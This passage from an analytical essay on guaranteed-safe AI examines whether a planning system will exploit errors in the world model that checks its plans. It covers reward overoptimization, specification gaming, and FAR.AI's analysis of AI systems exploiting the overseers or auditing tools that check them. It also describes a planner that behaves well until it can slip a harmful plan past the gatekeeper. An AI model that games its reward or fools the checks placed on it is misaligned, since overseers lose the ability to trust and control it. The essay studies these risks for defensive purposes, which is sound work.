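Tian and colleagues also tested pessimism, which penalizes plans about which the model is uncertain. They trained four more predictors for Wall and penalized plans on which the five disagreed, which raised success after 30 rounds from 39 to 61 per cent. Their own remedy worked better. It uses a small network to infer which actions would have produced the predicted states, and penalizes plans whose actions do not match. This raised success to 76 per cent on Wall and from 64 to 79 per cent on Cube.

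The same penalty did not significantly improve success on tasks where the planner had not been exploiting the model, and on two of them success was lower with it, falling from 67 to 52 per cent and from 100 to 92. Even with the penalty, success on Wall still fell from 76 to 65 per cent when Tian and colleagues doubled the number of search rounds.

Another remedy is to train the model on the planner's own plans. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) observes that planning drives the model into states that were rare in its training data, so it repeatedly corrects the trajectories the planner produces and trains the model on them. This directly addresses the problem of measuring the model's error rate on the wrong plans. But someone must find out what those plans actually do, which for a dangerous plan requires either a trustworthy simulator or carrying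 out the plan.

### Reward models

Researchers have mapped the effect of search strength most precisely for reward models, which predict how much people will like a text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts. They then optimized answers for a proxy's score and recorded the gold score. Let *s* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized answers and the original ones. The gain in gold score followed

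- *s*(α − β*s*) when they picked the best of *n* answers, and
- *s*(α − β log *s*) when they used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on the score.

The constant α describes how fast optimization produces gains at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors cancel them. For best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *s* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that value. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *s* = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxies reached higher peaks, but Gao and colleagues found no comparably clean law for the amount of training data.

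Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They model the true rewards of answers as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. For a policy that has learned from *M* comparisons and stays within a divergence of *K*, they prove that the expected gain is at most

σ √(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The part with *K* follows from an inequality that limits how much a shift of size *K* can raise an average. For any positive *t*, the gain is at most *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2, and the best choice of *t* gives σ√(2*K*). The other part holds because the policy knows nothing about answers that appear in no comparison, so at best it can pick the best of the 2*M* or fewer that do.

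To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on *M* comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, with *M* ranging from 600 to 300,000, and had each proxy choose the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold reward each proxy reached closely followed √(log *M*) (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxies, against 0.571 for a straight line in *M*). Across this 500-fold increase in data, √(log *M*) rises by only 40 per cent.

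Picking the best of *n* answers uses a divergence of about ln *n*, so the formula implies that comparing more than roughly *pM* answers cannot raise the upper limit on the gain. If world models behaved the same way, a planner that compared a hundred times as many plans would need about a hundred times as much data to benefit from the extra search. This extrapolates from a simple model of rewards, and the theorem concerns average reward, not the chance of a rare disaster.

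Smooth curves like these may not predict every failure. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on rewards that differed slightly from the intended ones. They varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training time and the precision of actions and observations. In a traffic simulation, the reward was average speed, although the designers cared about commuting time. Smaller networks learned to merge cars onto the motorway. Beyond a certain size, networks instead made a car block the slip road, which kept the motorway fast and left other drivers waiting. The true reward dropped abruptly at that size, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning.

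### Plans that pass a check

No one claimed that these learned models erred only on the safe side, and none came with a proof. The experiments therefore support the selection argument, but they do not test the proponents' reply that a conservative model has no dangerous errors to select. The experiments also differ from a gatekeeper setup in what the planner optimizes. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the planner minimized the distance predicted by the model, so every underestimate of distance improved a plan's score. In the tank, the planner's score is throughput and the predicted temperature is only a limit, so an error that only overestimates throughput would lose the owners some product without making the tank less safe.

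Some recent systems formally verify a plan before acting on it. *SafeInferCom* (2026) checks a robot's plan against a symbolic description of the task, including which actions are possible in which states. Its guarantee does not cover omissions in that description or failures of perception and physical execution. When the symbolic description also defines the test problem, it matches the problem exactly, so the verifier cannot wrongly certify a plan.

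*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) offers a statistical certificate for planners that use learned models. It starts with the model's predicted improvement over always taking one fixed action, then adjusts for the model's error and for how poorly the training data cover the planner's choices. An error rate from ordinary behaviour needs such a correction before it applies to an optimized plan. But the certificate is an estimate and concerns average performance, so it cannot bound the probability of a disaster.

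*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) comes closest to testing a gatekeeper. A simulated robot has to reach a series of goals without touching a hazard, and an episode ends at the first violation. Younger used only recorded data to train a world model and a "barrier", a network that estimates the distance to the nearest hazard. To pass the check, a plan must keep this distance above a chosen safety margin in the model and must not approach the margin too fast. Both the model and the barrier are learned, so passing the check doesn't prove that a plan is safe in the simulator.

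Younger ran two sampling planners, first with 512 candidate plans per round and then with 65,536. The closest equivalent to a wrongly certified plan in these tests is an unwarned violation, meaning that no plan in the ten steps before the violation had failed the check. Over 720 episodes per setting, unwarned violations rose from 5 to 7 with one planner and from 6 to 13 with the other. Critics would expect an increase, but these counts are too small to be conclusive. If the larger search made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 6 and 13 would still occur about one time in six.

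The check helped predict violations. About 1 in 2,000 steps with a passing plan was followed by a violation within ten steps, compared with about 1 in 30 steps with a failing plan. For each planner, at least 93 per cent of violations came after a plan that had failed the check. Younger's planners had no fallback and acted on failing plans anyway, whereas a gatekeeper would have refused them.

These figures hold for safety margins of at least 0.1 metres. Younger also tested a planner that improves a sampled plan step by step and reports whether the result satisfies all constraints in the model. On the easier of the two tasks, without a margin, 97 per cent of its plans satisfied the constraints in the model, but 57 per cent of episodes ended in a violation. A margin of half a metre cut violations to 7 per cent, but also reduced the return, which measures progress towards the goals, from a peak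 of 1.9 at a margin of 0.1 metres to 0.6.

On the harder task, which had more obstacles, widening the margin from 0.2 to 0.5 metres raised violations from 13 to 43 per cent. On 26 per cent of steps, the planner reported that it could find no acceptable plan nearby, but moved anyway. A backup policy would have reduced performance instead of safety on those steps, provided that it was safe from the robot's position at the time.

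## Whether the planner counts as an adversary of the model that checks it

None of the planners in these experiments intended to defeat the model it planned with. Writers on guaranteed safe AI nevertheless often describe a powerful planner as an adversary, and some critics reply that this assumes the worst without cause. The word "adversary" covers three situations:

- In deliberate exploitation, the planner has an aim that a harmful plan would serve, and it tries to get such a plan past the gatekeeper.
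- In blind exploitation, the planner has no such aim, but its search favours plans that the world model misjudges.
- In trained exploitation, developers train the planner on the gatekeeper's verdicts, so that training itself rewards dangerous plans that the model passes by mistake.

### What the planner has to know

Deliberate exploitation requires the planner to know something about the world that the model leaves out. Suppose a planner wants the heated tank to overheat. Every accepted schedule is safe in the model, so a planner that knows only the model can't tell which of them would do harm. If it also knows that the liquid heats faster with the drain shut, it can submit the four-minute burst of steam that the gatekeeper wrongly certifies. Even a planner that knows only that the engineers measured their heating rates with the drain open can gamble on schedules that shut it.

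Such a planner may consider only one schedule, so counting the candidates it compared would show no optimization pressure. The pressure does show up as divergence from a base distribution. If operators would write that schedule once in a million times, a planner that always submits it diverges from them by about 20 bits.

Deliberate exploitation threatens any guarantee that tolerates rare errors, because the planner needs only one error and doesn't care how much throughput it loses. Foaming that ruins the product would deter a planner that seeks throughput, but not one that seeks overheating. A clean record is weak evidence of safety, since the planner could submit ordinary schedules for years until a harmful one served its aim. The model fully protects against such a planner only if it wrongly certifies none of the plans the planner could submit.

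Blind exploitation needs only a search and a payoff linked to the model's errors, so the planner does not have to know where the model is wrong. The search for throughput that leads to a shut drain is an example. As its title suggests, the essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* places the danger in the optimizing. It imagines builders who expect nothing to go badly wrong because their system is as far from an agent with misaligned goals as anyone could reasonably ask. Blind exploitation threatens guarantees whose error rate comes from ordinary plans. It does not affect bounds that hold for every plan, and it does not tend to find errors unrelated to the payoff.

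Trained exploitation doesn't require explicit knowledge either, because training stores the information from the verdicts in the planner's weights. But verdicts give information only about the model, so a planner can learn from them exactly which schedules reach 50 degrees in the model without learning which ones reach it in the tank. To find where the two differ, it also needs information about the tank itself, such as the measured throughput. Trained exploitation threatens the same guarantees as blind exploitation, and it also makes the gatekeeper's refusals less useful as a warning.

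### Ability and incentive

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, analyses a similar arrangement, used in many proposals for aligning AI, in which helper systems train or check a main system that acts in the world. The essay assumes that the helpers have exploitable weaknesses, as in its view all machine-learning systems of its time did. It argues that whether the main system would exploit them depends on its ability and incentive to do so.

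The main system's ability to attack the helper depends on its computing power and access. It may have only rough information about how the helper works, be able to query it, or have the helper's full code and weights. The essay advises against relying on secrecy, since human researchers have carried out many successful attacks without any access to their target. Keeping a gatekeeper secret would also conflict with the engineers' wish to have outsiders audit the world model.

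Incentive depends mainly on whether the helper's output feeds into what the main system optimizes. The essay gives these ratings, which it labels subjective:

| How developers use the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a learned reward for reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| As an overseer, for example in a debate between AIs | Medium | High | High |
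| As a source of behaviour to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| As a model that consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| As an auditing tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In imitative iterated distillation and amplification, a model consults copies of itself. The essay rates the model's ability as an adversary high because the model has a lot of information about its own weaknesses. But it gains nothing by asking its copies questions that would make them fail, so optimization pushes it to avoid those weaknesses.

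A gatekeeper that only checks finished plans resembles an auditing tool. The essay warns that such tools come under optimization pressure when developers use their results to abort a training run or change its settings, much as researchers overfit to a test set by consulting it too often. If the tank's engineers adjust the planner's training every time the gatekeeper refuses too many schedules, they are manually training the planner on the gatekeeper's verdicts.

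The same essay reports that skill alone does not protect a system. Researchers trained an adversary against the Go program KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The adversary won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version, and attacks still worked when KataGo searched through up to 10 million steps before each move. This is a warning about learned world models in particular, since a few hundred lines of proof-checking code have little in common with a neural network. The adversary also learned from real wins and losses, whereas a planner trained on verdicts alone gets no feedback on whether a schedule that passed actually overheated the tank.

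### Whether safety properties must withstand an adversary

A property is adversarially robust if it holds even on inputs chosen to break it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues from Goodhart's law that rough measures of what people want will not be good enough for aligning powerful AI, because it involves strong optimization. In an online debate about this claim, one participant asked where the adversary would come from. Users try to break chatbots, and rival AIs might attack one another, but a single well-built system has no obvious adversary inside it. The participant argued that if a system tries to break its own safety properties, its builders have already made a serious mistake somewhere else.

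Another participant answered that the planning module is the adversary. The argument has three premises:

1. An agent scores possible outcomes with a value function that is right in ordinary cases but gives some bad outcomes a high score.
2. Its planning module searches for plans that lead to the highest score.
3. Some of the wrongly scored outcomes beat every good one.

A capable planning module will therefore tend to find the flaws, even if the agent is content with the result. The participant's example is an AI that should produce diamonds, but whose objective also counts "Liemonds", fakes that are much cheaper to make. The AI makes Liemonds because they score just as well on its objective and it can make far more of them.

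The opposing side denies the second premise. Alex Turner argues in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* that an agent's values are influences on its decisions, and that its search serves them without trying to maximize any score. He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares about working hard. The other cares about doing whatever the mother would judge to be hard work, so any plan that fools her suits that child perfectly. The mother needs to be able to judge every possible plan correctly only for the second child.

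Turner argues that a sensible agent avoids its own blind spots. For example, an agent that values diamonds chooses plans by how many diamonds it expects them to produce. It can also predict the results of its own thinking, and it expects to end up with fewer diamonds if it searches for ideas that would fool it than if it improves its methods of synthesis, so it improves its methods. The agent may still pick a bad plan through an unlucky error, but it doesn't look for such errors. Turner accepts that an agent that maximizes an imperfect grader's score will exploit the grader.

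The defender of the planning-module view doubted that an agent's restraint would happen to cover the flaws. If habits of thought rule out 995 of 1,000 bad plans, a good search may still find one of the other five. Opponents replied that the agent has no reason to look for those five, because it was rewarded during training for making diamonds, and making Liemonds takes different steps. One reply added that strong optimization during training doesn't turn the training objective into the system's goal. For instance, developers trained the language model GPT-3 very heavily to predict text, but when asked to choose its own training data, it doesn't pick the text that is easiest to predict.

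Both sides agreed that if an agent in effect scores every possible future and favours the best, the scoring has to be adversarially robust. They disagreed about whether capable agents work like that. One side thought that any good planner approximates such a search, and the other thought that approximating one would waste effort and perform badly.

Much of this disagreement matters less for a gatekeeper. Turner's agent avoids fooling itself because doing so would harm the things it values. A planner that cares only about throughput has no such reason to protect the accuracy of the gatekeeper's world model, which it treats as an outside restriction. Turner's argument would apply if the planner also cared about keeping the real liquid below 50 degrees. That would be a valuable second safeguard, but the guarantee would then depend on the planner's values, and a gatekeeper is meant to let people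 use a planner whose values they can't verify. The same reasoning answers the objection that only a badly built system would contain an adversary, because the gatekeeper is there in case the planner is badly built.

A related objection concerns standards of evidence. A contributor to the discussion *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* observes that computer-security experts give credit for a proposed failure only when someone demonstrates it. The contributor accepts two kinds of AI failure as demonstrated, including specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its objective as written but not as intended. Blind exploitation of a world model is similar, and Tian and colleagues demonstrated it in simulation when their planners chose actions that worked only in the model. By this standard, the case for blind exploitation is much stronger than that for deliberate exploitation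 of a gatekeeper, for which the experiments on learned models provide no evidence.

### Vulnerabilities that no proof excludes

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, holds a view close to Wentworth's but draws the opposite conclusion about formal methods. He argues that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that increasingly powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every vulnerability. He concludes that any approach that works against powerful AI must use proofs.

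Omohundro's premise also applies to the world model, because a proof excludes a vulnerability only if the model represents it. If a powerful planner finds every vulnerability that proofs don't exclude, it will find the shut drain. Taken literally, the premise supports the thesis that enough optimization pressure defeats any model with a dangerous error.

Omohundro argues that engineers can deal with the complexity of the world by choosing what they have to model. Chip designers, for example, follow design rules that make a chip's behaviour predictable. To protect a device against tampering, engineers would need a model of the device and proofs that it resists a stated class of attackers. For a machine that synthesizes DNA, a biosafety board, rather than a verifier, would decide which sequences are safe for humans and approve a list of them, and the gatekeeper would stop the machine from making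 anything else. The formal model then doesn't have to include human biology, but the board's judgement has to be right.

The tank's owners could do the same by approving a list of schedules they have already run and measured. The planner would choose among them according to the day's conditions, so however hard it searched, it could not select an untested combination of steam and drain. But the plant could never run a better schedule than those on the list.

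The premise that the planner acts as an adversary is stronger than the evidence supports. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, longer search did little or no damage in six of the 13 combinations tested. A search that isn't looking for the model's errors will still find those that raise a plan's score, but only a planner with a motive to find errors and very good knowledge of the world would come close to finding all of them.

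### Three planners for the heated tank

The first planner learns from past schedules to imitate the plant's operators, and it submits one typical schedule for each shift. It is no more likely than the operators were to choose actions that the model gets wrong, and the records show the operators shutting the drain during steam in one minute out of a thousand. The model's error rate on those records therefore also applies to the planner's schedules, as long as the imitation is good and the plant stays the same. FAR.AI's essay rates imitation as one of the safest methods for this reason, though it notes that imitation reaches only about human performance and that a trained imitator could still develop aims of its own.

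Owners who want more output could draw 10,000 schedules from this planner and keep the most productive. As a comparison, a participant in the forum debate imagined taking 10,000 pictures from a network that generates realistic faces and keeping the five that a flawed face detector scores highest. The participant would bet that all five still show faces, whereas changing the pixels directly to raise the detector's score would produce nonsense. Choosing one picture in 10,000 is only about 13 bits of selection, and the generator rarely produces the strange images that fool the detector. The comparison is reassuring for the tank if operators almost never shut the drain during heating. If they do so on one shift in a hundred, about a hundred of the 10,000 schedules will contain the error, and the planner may well pick one of them.

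The second planner searches directly for the schedule with the highest throughput. Its schedules will cluster near the 50-degree limit, but its search favors shutting the drain only if it learned about throughput from production records rather than from the world model. Shutting the drain for that reason is blind exploitation, because the planner need not represent that the liquid is too hot.

The third planner learns from the gatekeeper's verdicts. If acceptance is its whole reward, it can get the maximum by leaving the steam valve closed all day. Every accepted schedule gets the same reward, whether or not the model judged it correctly, so training favours wrongly certified schedules over dangerous ones that the gatekeeper rejects, but not over correctly certified ones.

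That difference matters once the planner also earns a reward for measured throughput. Suppose the owners train a planner on measured throughput alone. The gatekeeper refuses 900 of its 1,000 schedules because the liquid gets too hot in the model, and wrongly certifies ten of the 100 it accepts. The backup policy runs the tank for the 900 refused shifts, so a wrongly certified schedule runs on 1 per cent of shifts. To reduce the wasted capacity, the owners retrain the planner so that a refused schedule earns nothing. Suppose the planner then stops submitting the kind of schedule that the gatekeeper refuses, while the mix of accepted schedules stays the same. A wrongly certified schedule now runs on 10 per cent of shifts, although the model is no worse than before. The refusal rate has fallen from 90 per cent to almost zero, which the owners could easily mistake for progress.

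Further training can also change the share of accepted schedules that are wrongly certified. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each round multiplies a schedule's probability by e^(ηr), where r is its reward and η is the learning rate, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If wrongly certified schedules earn Δ more reward than other accepted schedules, each round multiplies their odds relative to those schedules by e^(ηΔ). With ηΔ = 0.1 and a starting share of one in a thousand, wrongly certified schedules make up more than half of the accepted ones after 70 rounds, which takes just over three weeks at three shifts a day and one round per shift. If acceptance is the only reward, Δ is zero and the share stays at one in a thousand.

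This model of training leaves out exploration, and a planner that never tries shutting the drain cannot learn that doing so is rewarded. It also assumes that nothing goes visibly wrong. The owners would notice a tank that overheats every few days long before the 70th round, unless the harm was slow or hard to see.

### Which design choices make the planner adversarial

Whether the planner acts as an adversary depends most on its reward. Measured throughput gives it information about the real tank, and the gatekeeper's verdicts give it information about the model. A planner that learns from both can find where the model is wrong about the tank, and is rewarded for doing so. Developers can withhold either one, but a planner trained without verdicts may submit mostly schedules that the gatekeeper rejects. Replacing measured throughput with predicted throughput avoids this problem, but then the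 planner isn't rewarded for real improvements that the model doesn't predict.

Information about the real tank can also help the gatekeeper. The owners could reduce the planner's reward whenever the measured temperature exceeds the model's prediction. If the model predicts at most 44 degrees and the thermometer shows 46, the planner loses reward even though nothing dangerous has happened. It then learns to avoid the conditions in which the model underestimates heat instead of exploiting them. This works provided that small errors appear before dangerous ones and the planner cannot raise its reward by disturbing the thermometer.

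The amount of feedback also matters, because the planner learns very little from a bare refusal. If it is told that the predicted maximum was 50.3 degrees, it can work out how much steam to cut, and after enough such messages it can run every schedule right up to the limit. Engineers will want to send detailed messages because that makes the planner more useful. Clearing the planner's memory between shifts would stop it from carrying this knowledge over, but would not stop a long search within a single shift.

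Opacity alone doesn't make a network that imitates operators more adversarial than a simple one. A stronger proof-searching AI isn't more adversarial either, because it can only prove what is true in the model. But it widens the set of plans the gatekeeper accepts, including any unsafe plans that are safe in the model but whose proofs were previously too hard to find.

None of these choices rules out deliberate exploitation. FAR.AI suggests in its essay that a main system might try to fool even a single final check if it had long-term objectives and understood its own situation. Developers can make this less likely by rewarding the planner for one shift at a time and by not giving it plant data that the model's builders lack. But they would have to infer the planner's aims and knowledge from its behaviour, and a planner waiting for an opportunity to exploit the model would behave well until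 then. With such a planner, the model's worst error limits how much the guarantee can be trusted.

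## Models that err only on the safe side

Proponents' main reply to the argument from optimization pressure is that engineers can build a sound over-approximation, a model that includes everything the real system can do. Such a model's errors can only make the gatekeeper too strict, so its worst error matters much less.

Nora Ammann argues for models that err only on the safe side in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In formal methods, a model is sound if everything it implies about the system is true, and complete if everything true about the system follows from it. Ammann argues that a safety guarantee needs soundness above all and does not need completeness.

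### Why the planner's search stops mattering

An ordinary simulator gives one next state for each state and action, while a sound over-approximation gives a set. Let F(*x*, *u*) be the set of real states that can follow the real state *x* when the plan takes action *u*. The model has coarser states, and G(*s*, *u*) is the set of model states it allows after the model state *s* under the same action. An abstraction relation α assigns to each real state *x* the model states that describe it. For the tank, *x* includes the temperature and motion of the liquid at every point, while a model state may record only that the hottest liquid is between 44 and 45 degrees.

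There are two ways to get from a real state to a description of the next one. One can let the real system move and then describe the result, or describe the current state and then let the model move. A footnote in the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues calls the model a sound abstraction if the second way covers everything that the first way can produce. They state the condition for probabilistic systems. Without probabilities it becomes

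α(F(*x*, *u*)) ⊆ G(α(*x*), *u*) for every real state *x* and every action *u*,

where ⊆ means "is contained in", and applying a function to a set means collecting its results for all the members.

The specification also has to carry over. The engineers mark some model states as bad, in such a way that every unsafe real state has at least one bad model state among its descriptions. To check a plan with actions *u*₀, *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, the verifier starts from a set R₀ that contains every description of the real starting state *x*₀. It then computes R₁ = G(R₀, *u*₀), R₂ = G(R₁, *u*₁) and so on, and certifies the plan if none of these sets contains a bad state. A short proof shows that every certified plan is safe in reality:

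1. At the start, α(*x*₀) ⊆ R₀, because the engineers chose R₀ that way.
2. Suppose α(*x*ₜ) ⊆ Rₜ at some step *t*. Whatever the real system does next, α(*x*ₜ₊₁) ⊆ α(F(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ)) ⊆ G(α(*x*ₜ), *u*ₜ) ⊆ G(Rₜ, *u*ₜ) = Rₜ₊₁.
3. The descriptions of the real state therefore stay inside the computed sets at every step. Those sets contain no bad state, so the real state is never unsafe.

The proof does not depend on how the planner found the plan, how many candidates it compared or what its goal was. It therefore holds for a planner that exploits the model blindly, one that learned from the gatekeeper's verdicts and one whose goal is to overheat the tank.

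*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) uses this property. Its method builds an abstraction of a system with random, nonlinear dynamics and derives a set of permitted control inputs from it. While the system runs, an optimizer picks the permitted input with the best predicted performance. The guarantee covers the whole permitted set, so a stronger optimizer improves performance without weakening the guarantee.

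Engineers can never be certain that a model of a physical process is sound. Suppose they give a probability of one in a thousand that it is unsound somewhere. The probability that the planner submits a wrongly certified plan is then at most one in a thousand, whether it compares ten plans or a trillion, because no plan is wrongly certified if the model is sound. In the earlier worked example, the error rate among certified plans was one in a thousand, but the risk could rise far above that as the planner compared more plans.

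This advantage has two limits. The doubt about the model's soundness applies to every shift at once, so if the model is unsound, a strong planner may exploit it day after day. The engineers must also base their figure for that doubt on reasons to think the model is sound for every state and action, which a record of ordinary shifts cannot provide.

### Accuracy and exactness

Ammann's distinction between accuracy and exactness explains what went wrong with the shut drain. The model's heating range of 1.5 to 2.2 degrees a minute was inexact, which did no harm. It was also inaccurate because it did not contain the real rate of 3, and measuring the range to more decimal places would not fix that.

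If the model allows a wider range of heating rates, up to 3.2 degrees a minute, three minutes of steam can heat the liquid from 40 degrees to at most 49.6, and the gatekeeper admits a three-minute schedule. Four minutes could heat it to 52.8, so the gatekeeper refuses the four-minute schedule that overheated the tank, even when the drain is open and the schedule would be safe. The plant therefore loses a minute of steam per burst.

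Engineers who know about the drain can make the model less cautious by allowing up to 2.2 degrees a minute when the drain is open and 3.2 when it is shut. The gatekeeper can then admit four minutes of steam with the drain open. Engineers who have never thought about the drain can still limit the heating rate by installing a stirrer that keeps all the liquid at one temperature. At any valve setting, the liquid then heats no faster than the maximum rate at which the steam supply can deliver heat, divided by the heat capacity of the smallest amount of liquid in the tank.

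### What the safe side costs

The price of soundness depends on what the system does with small disturbances. Let *x* be the deviation of some quantity from its intended value, starting at zero. In each step it changes to

*x*′ = *a*·*x* + *w*,

where the disturbance *w* can be anything between −0.1 and 0.1. In the worst case *w* pushes in the same direction every time, so after *n* steps the deviation can reach

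*r*ₙ = 0.1 × (1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*ⁿ⁻¹) = 0.1 × (*a*ⁿ − 1)/(*a* − 1),

where the last form holds unless *a* = 1.

| Steps | *a* = 0.8 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 2 | 19 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 3 | 118 |

When *a* = 0.8, the system corrects itself, as a warm tank does by losing heat to a cool room, and the deviation never exceeds 0.5. When *a* = 1.2, the deviation grows by a fifth at each step.

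Suppose the specification requires the deviation to stay below 3. For *a* = 1.2, the verifier can certify ten steps. At eleven steps the bound is 3.2, so no plan of that length can pass unless it reacts to what happens. The guarantee is then vacuous because the model is too permissive for any useful plan to pass. The owners could raise the limit to 120 and certify thirty steps, but that guarantee would be vacuous in a different way, because the limit would be too loose to be useful.

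A disturbance that always pushes the same way would produce the 118, so the figure is not a result of careless calculation. If *w* were drawn independently and uniformly from its range at each step, the standard deviation after thirty steps would be about 21. The rest of the gap comes from not assigning probabilities to the disturbances, which makes sense when the planner might influence them.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people nondeterministically, which means listing their possible behaviours without assigning probabilities. This can make it impossible to prove any plan safe. If the list includes an operator who opens the steam valve by hand and walks away, no schedule for the tank can pass. The engineers then need to make that behaviour impossible, for example by putting a lock on the valve, so that they can remove it from the list.

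Verifiers usually add further looseness, because they cannot compute the exact set of reachable states for a nonlinear system or a neural controller. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, explains the usual substitute, which is to find a simple shape, such as a box, that is guaranteed to contain every possible next state, and to repeat the calculation from there. The box includes states that the system cannot reach, and the next step starts from those too. Suppose the possible states form a square, and each step only rotates it by 45 degrees. The real set never grows, but the smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square, so after ten steps the verifier's box is 32 times as wide as the real set.

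Specialists call this the wrapping effect. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), it made errors compound rapidly when researchers first combined bounds for neural networks with bounds for the systems the networks controlled. Some later methods approximate the network by a polynomial over a range of inputs. This preserves the connection between each input and its output, so the verifier no longer has to assume that the worst state and the worst response occur together.

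### Keeping the bounds useful

Feedback helps most in limiting the deviation. If the controller of the unstable system measures *x* and subtracts 0.4·*x* in each step, the system follows *x*′ = 0.8·*x* + *w*, and the deviation always stays within 0.5.

The tank shows the same gain. Suppose a fixed schedule alternates one minute of steam with one minute of cold feed, which always cools the liquid by 1.8 degrees. In the original model each pair of minutes can warm the liquid by up to 0.4 degrees, so after twenty pairs it may be at 48 degrees, and another minute of steam could take it past 50. The verifier can therefore certify only the first forty minutes of an eight-hour shift. Suppose the planner instead submits a rule that opens the steam valve for a minute only when a thermometer reads below 47.5 degrees. If the reading is within 0.2 degrees of the hottest liquid and only steam heats the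 tank, the temperature stays below 47.5 + 0.2 + 2.2 = 49.9 degrees for the whole shift. The guarantee now depends on the thermometer, so the planner must not be able to disturb it.

This proof works because the rule keeps the liquid inside a safe region from which no allowed event can remove it. With such a region, called an invariant set, the verifier does not have to follow the system step by step. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) presents a probabilistic counterpart. Its method trains a neural policy together with a function V that is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and is at least some number λ in the unsafe region. The expected value of V must fall at every step until the system reaches its target or the unsafe region. Under these conditions, V has at most a 1/λ chance of ever reaching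 λ, so λ = 100 limits the risk of entering the unsafe region to 1 per cent, however long the system runs. The method requires a known model of the dynamics, and Žikelić and colleagues tested it on a simulated task with nine rooms.

A short proof can also protect a long operation if a reliable backup exists. In the black-box simplex architecture, which Ammann describes, the verifier checks only that an advanced controller keeps the system where a simpler backup controller can still rescue it. Suppose the backup in the unstable example can push *x* back by up to 0.5 in each step. At a deviation of 2, it can just hold the system, since 1.2 × 2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 2. From 2.5, the worst disturbances carry *x* past the limit of 3 within four steps, even with the backup pushing as hard as it can. The gatekeeper therefore needs to check only that the planner's next action keeps the deviation at 2 or less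 for every allowed disturbance. The system stays safe indefinitely, but it can never use the range between 2 and 3.

Finer model states reduce the looseness further. Suppose the tank's model tracks the temperature in bands one degree wide and starts in the band from 40 to 41. A minute of steam can heat the liquid to just under 43.2 degrees, which is in the band from 43 to 44, so the verifier must treat the next minute as starting from almost 44. After four minutes the bound is 52.2 degrees, and the gatekeeper refuses a schedule for which the original calculation gave 48.8 degrees. With bands a tenth of a degree wide, the bound is 48.9 and the schedule passes. The finer model needs ten times as many bands, and a system described by six quantities, each divided ten times more finely, would need a million times as many model states.

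### Approximations and initial conditions

Ammann's reply addresses two of Dickson's objections that bear directly on soundness. One is that proofs concern approximations of the world and, at best, cover short periods. The theorem partly answers this, because a proof about an approximation carries over to the world if the approximation is sound. Covering only short periods is also less of a problem than Dickson suggests, as long as a backup can take over. But the theorem assumes that the model allows everything the real tank can do, and the proof about the model does not establish this. Support for that assumption has to come from physics, measurement and the design of the tank.

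Ammann's example of a useful approximation is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation used three extra springs to represent the contact between the soft rubber and the ball, and this was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that the simplification has no certified error bound. The example is therefore evidence that coarse models can be useful, but not that anyone can show them to be sound.

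Many verification tools also assume the premise. *DARSY* (2026) reports that existing tools for this kind of abstraction require an exact model of the dynamics, often including the distribution of the noise. DARSY instead builds its abstraction from data, so its guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence.

Dickson's other objection is that a proof about the physical world needs detailed and complete data on the initial conditions. Ammann answers that this is true of a deterministic model, which predicts a single future, but that a model with uncertainty can start from a range of initial conditions. In the proof above, R₀ can contain every state in which the tank might start. If the thermometer is off by up to half a degree, the four-minute burst of steam reaches at most 49.3 degrees and still passes. If the tank could start 1.2 degrees or more above the thermometer reading, the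 burst fails.

Whether Dickson's objection holds depends on how initial errors grow. In the linear system, an initial uncertainty of *r* contributes *a*ⁿ·*r* after *n* steps. Over thirty steps, an uncertainty of 1 shrinks to about 0.001 if *a* = 0.8, while an uncertainty of 0.01 grows to 2.4 if *a* = 1.2, which is close to a limit of 3. The objection therefore holds for unstable systems without feedback, and for the chaotic domains that Ammann already excludes. Dickson's other doubts, that threats may be too complex to model and that help from AI may arrive too late, are about who could build the models.

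### Whether useful sound models exist

Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) raises a harder objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds, who is also the commenter who called the proponents' claim "risible", maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing tool, and declined an offer to co-author the position paper.

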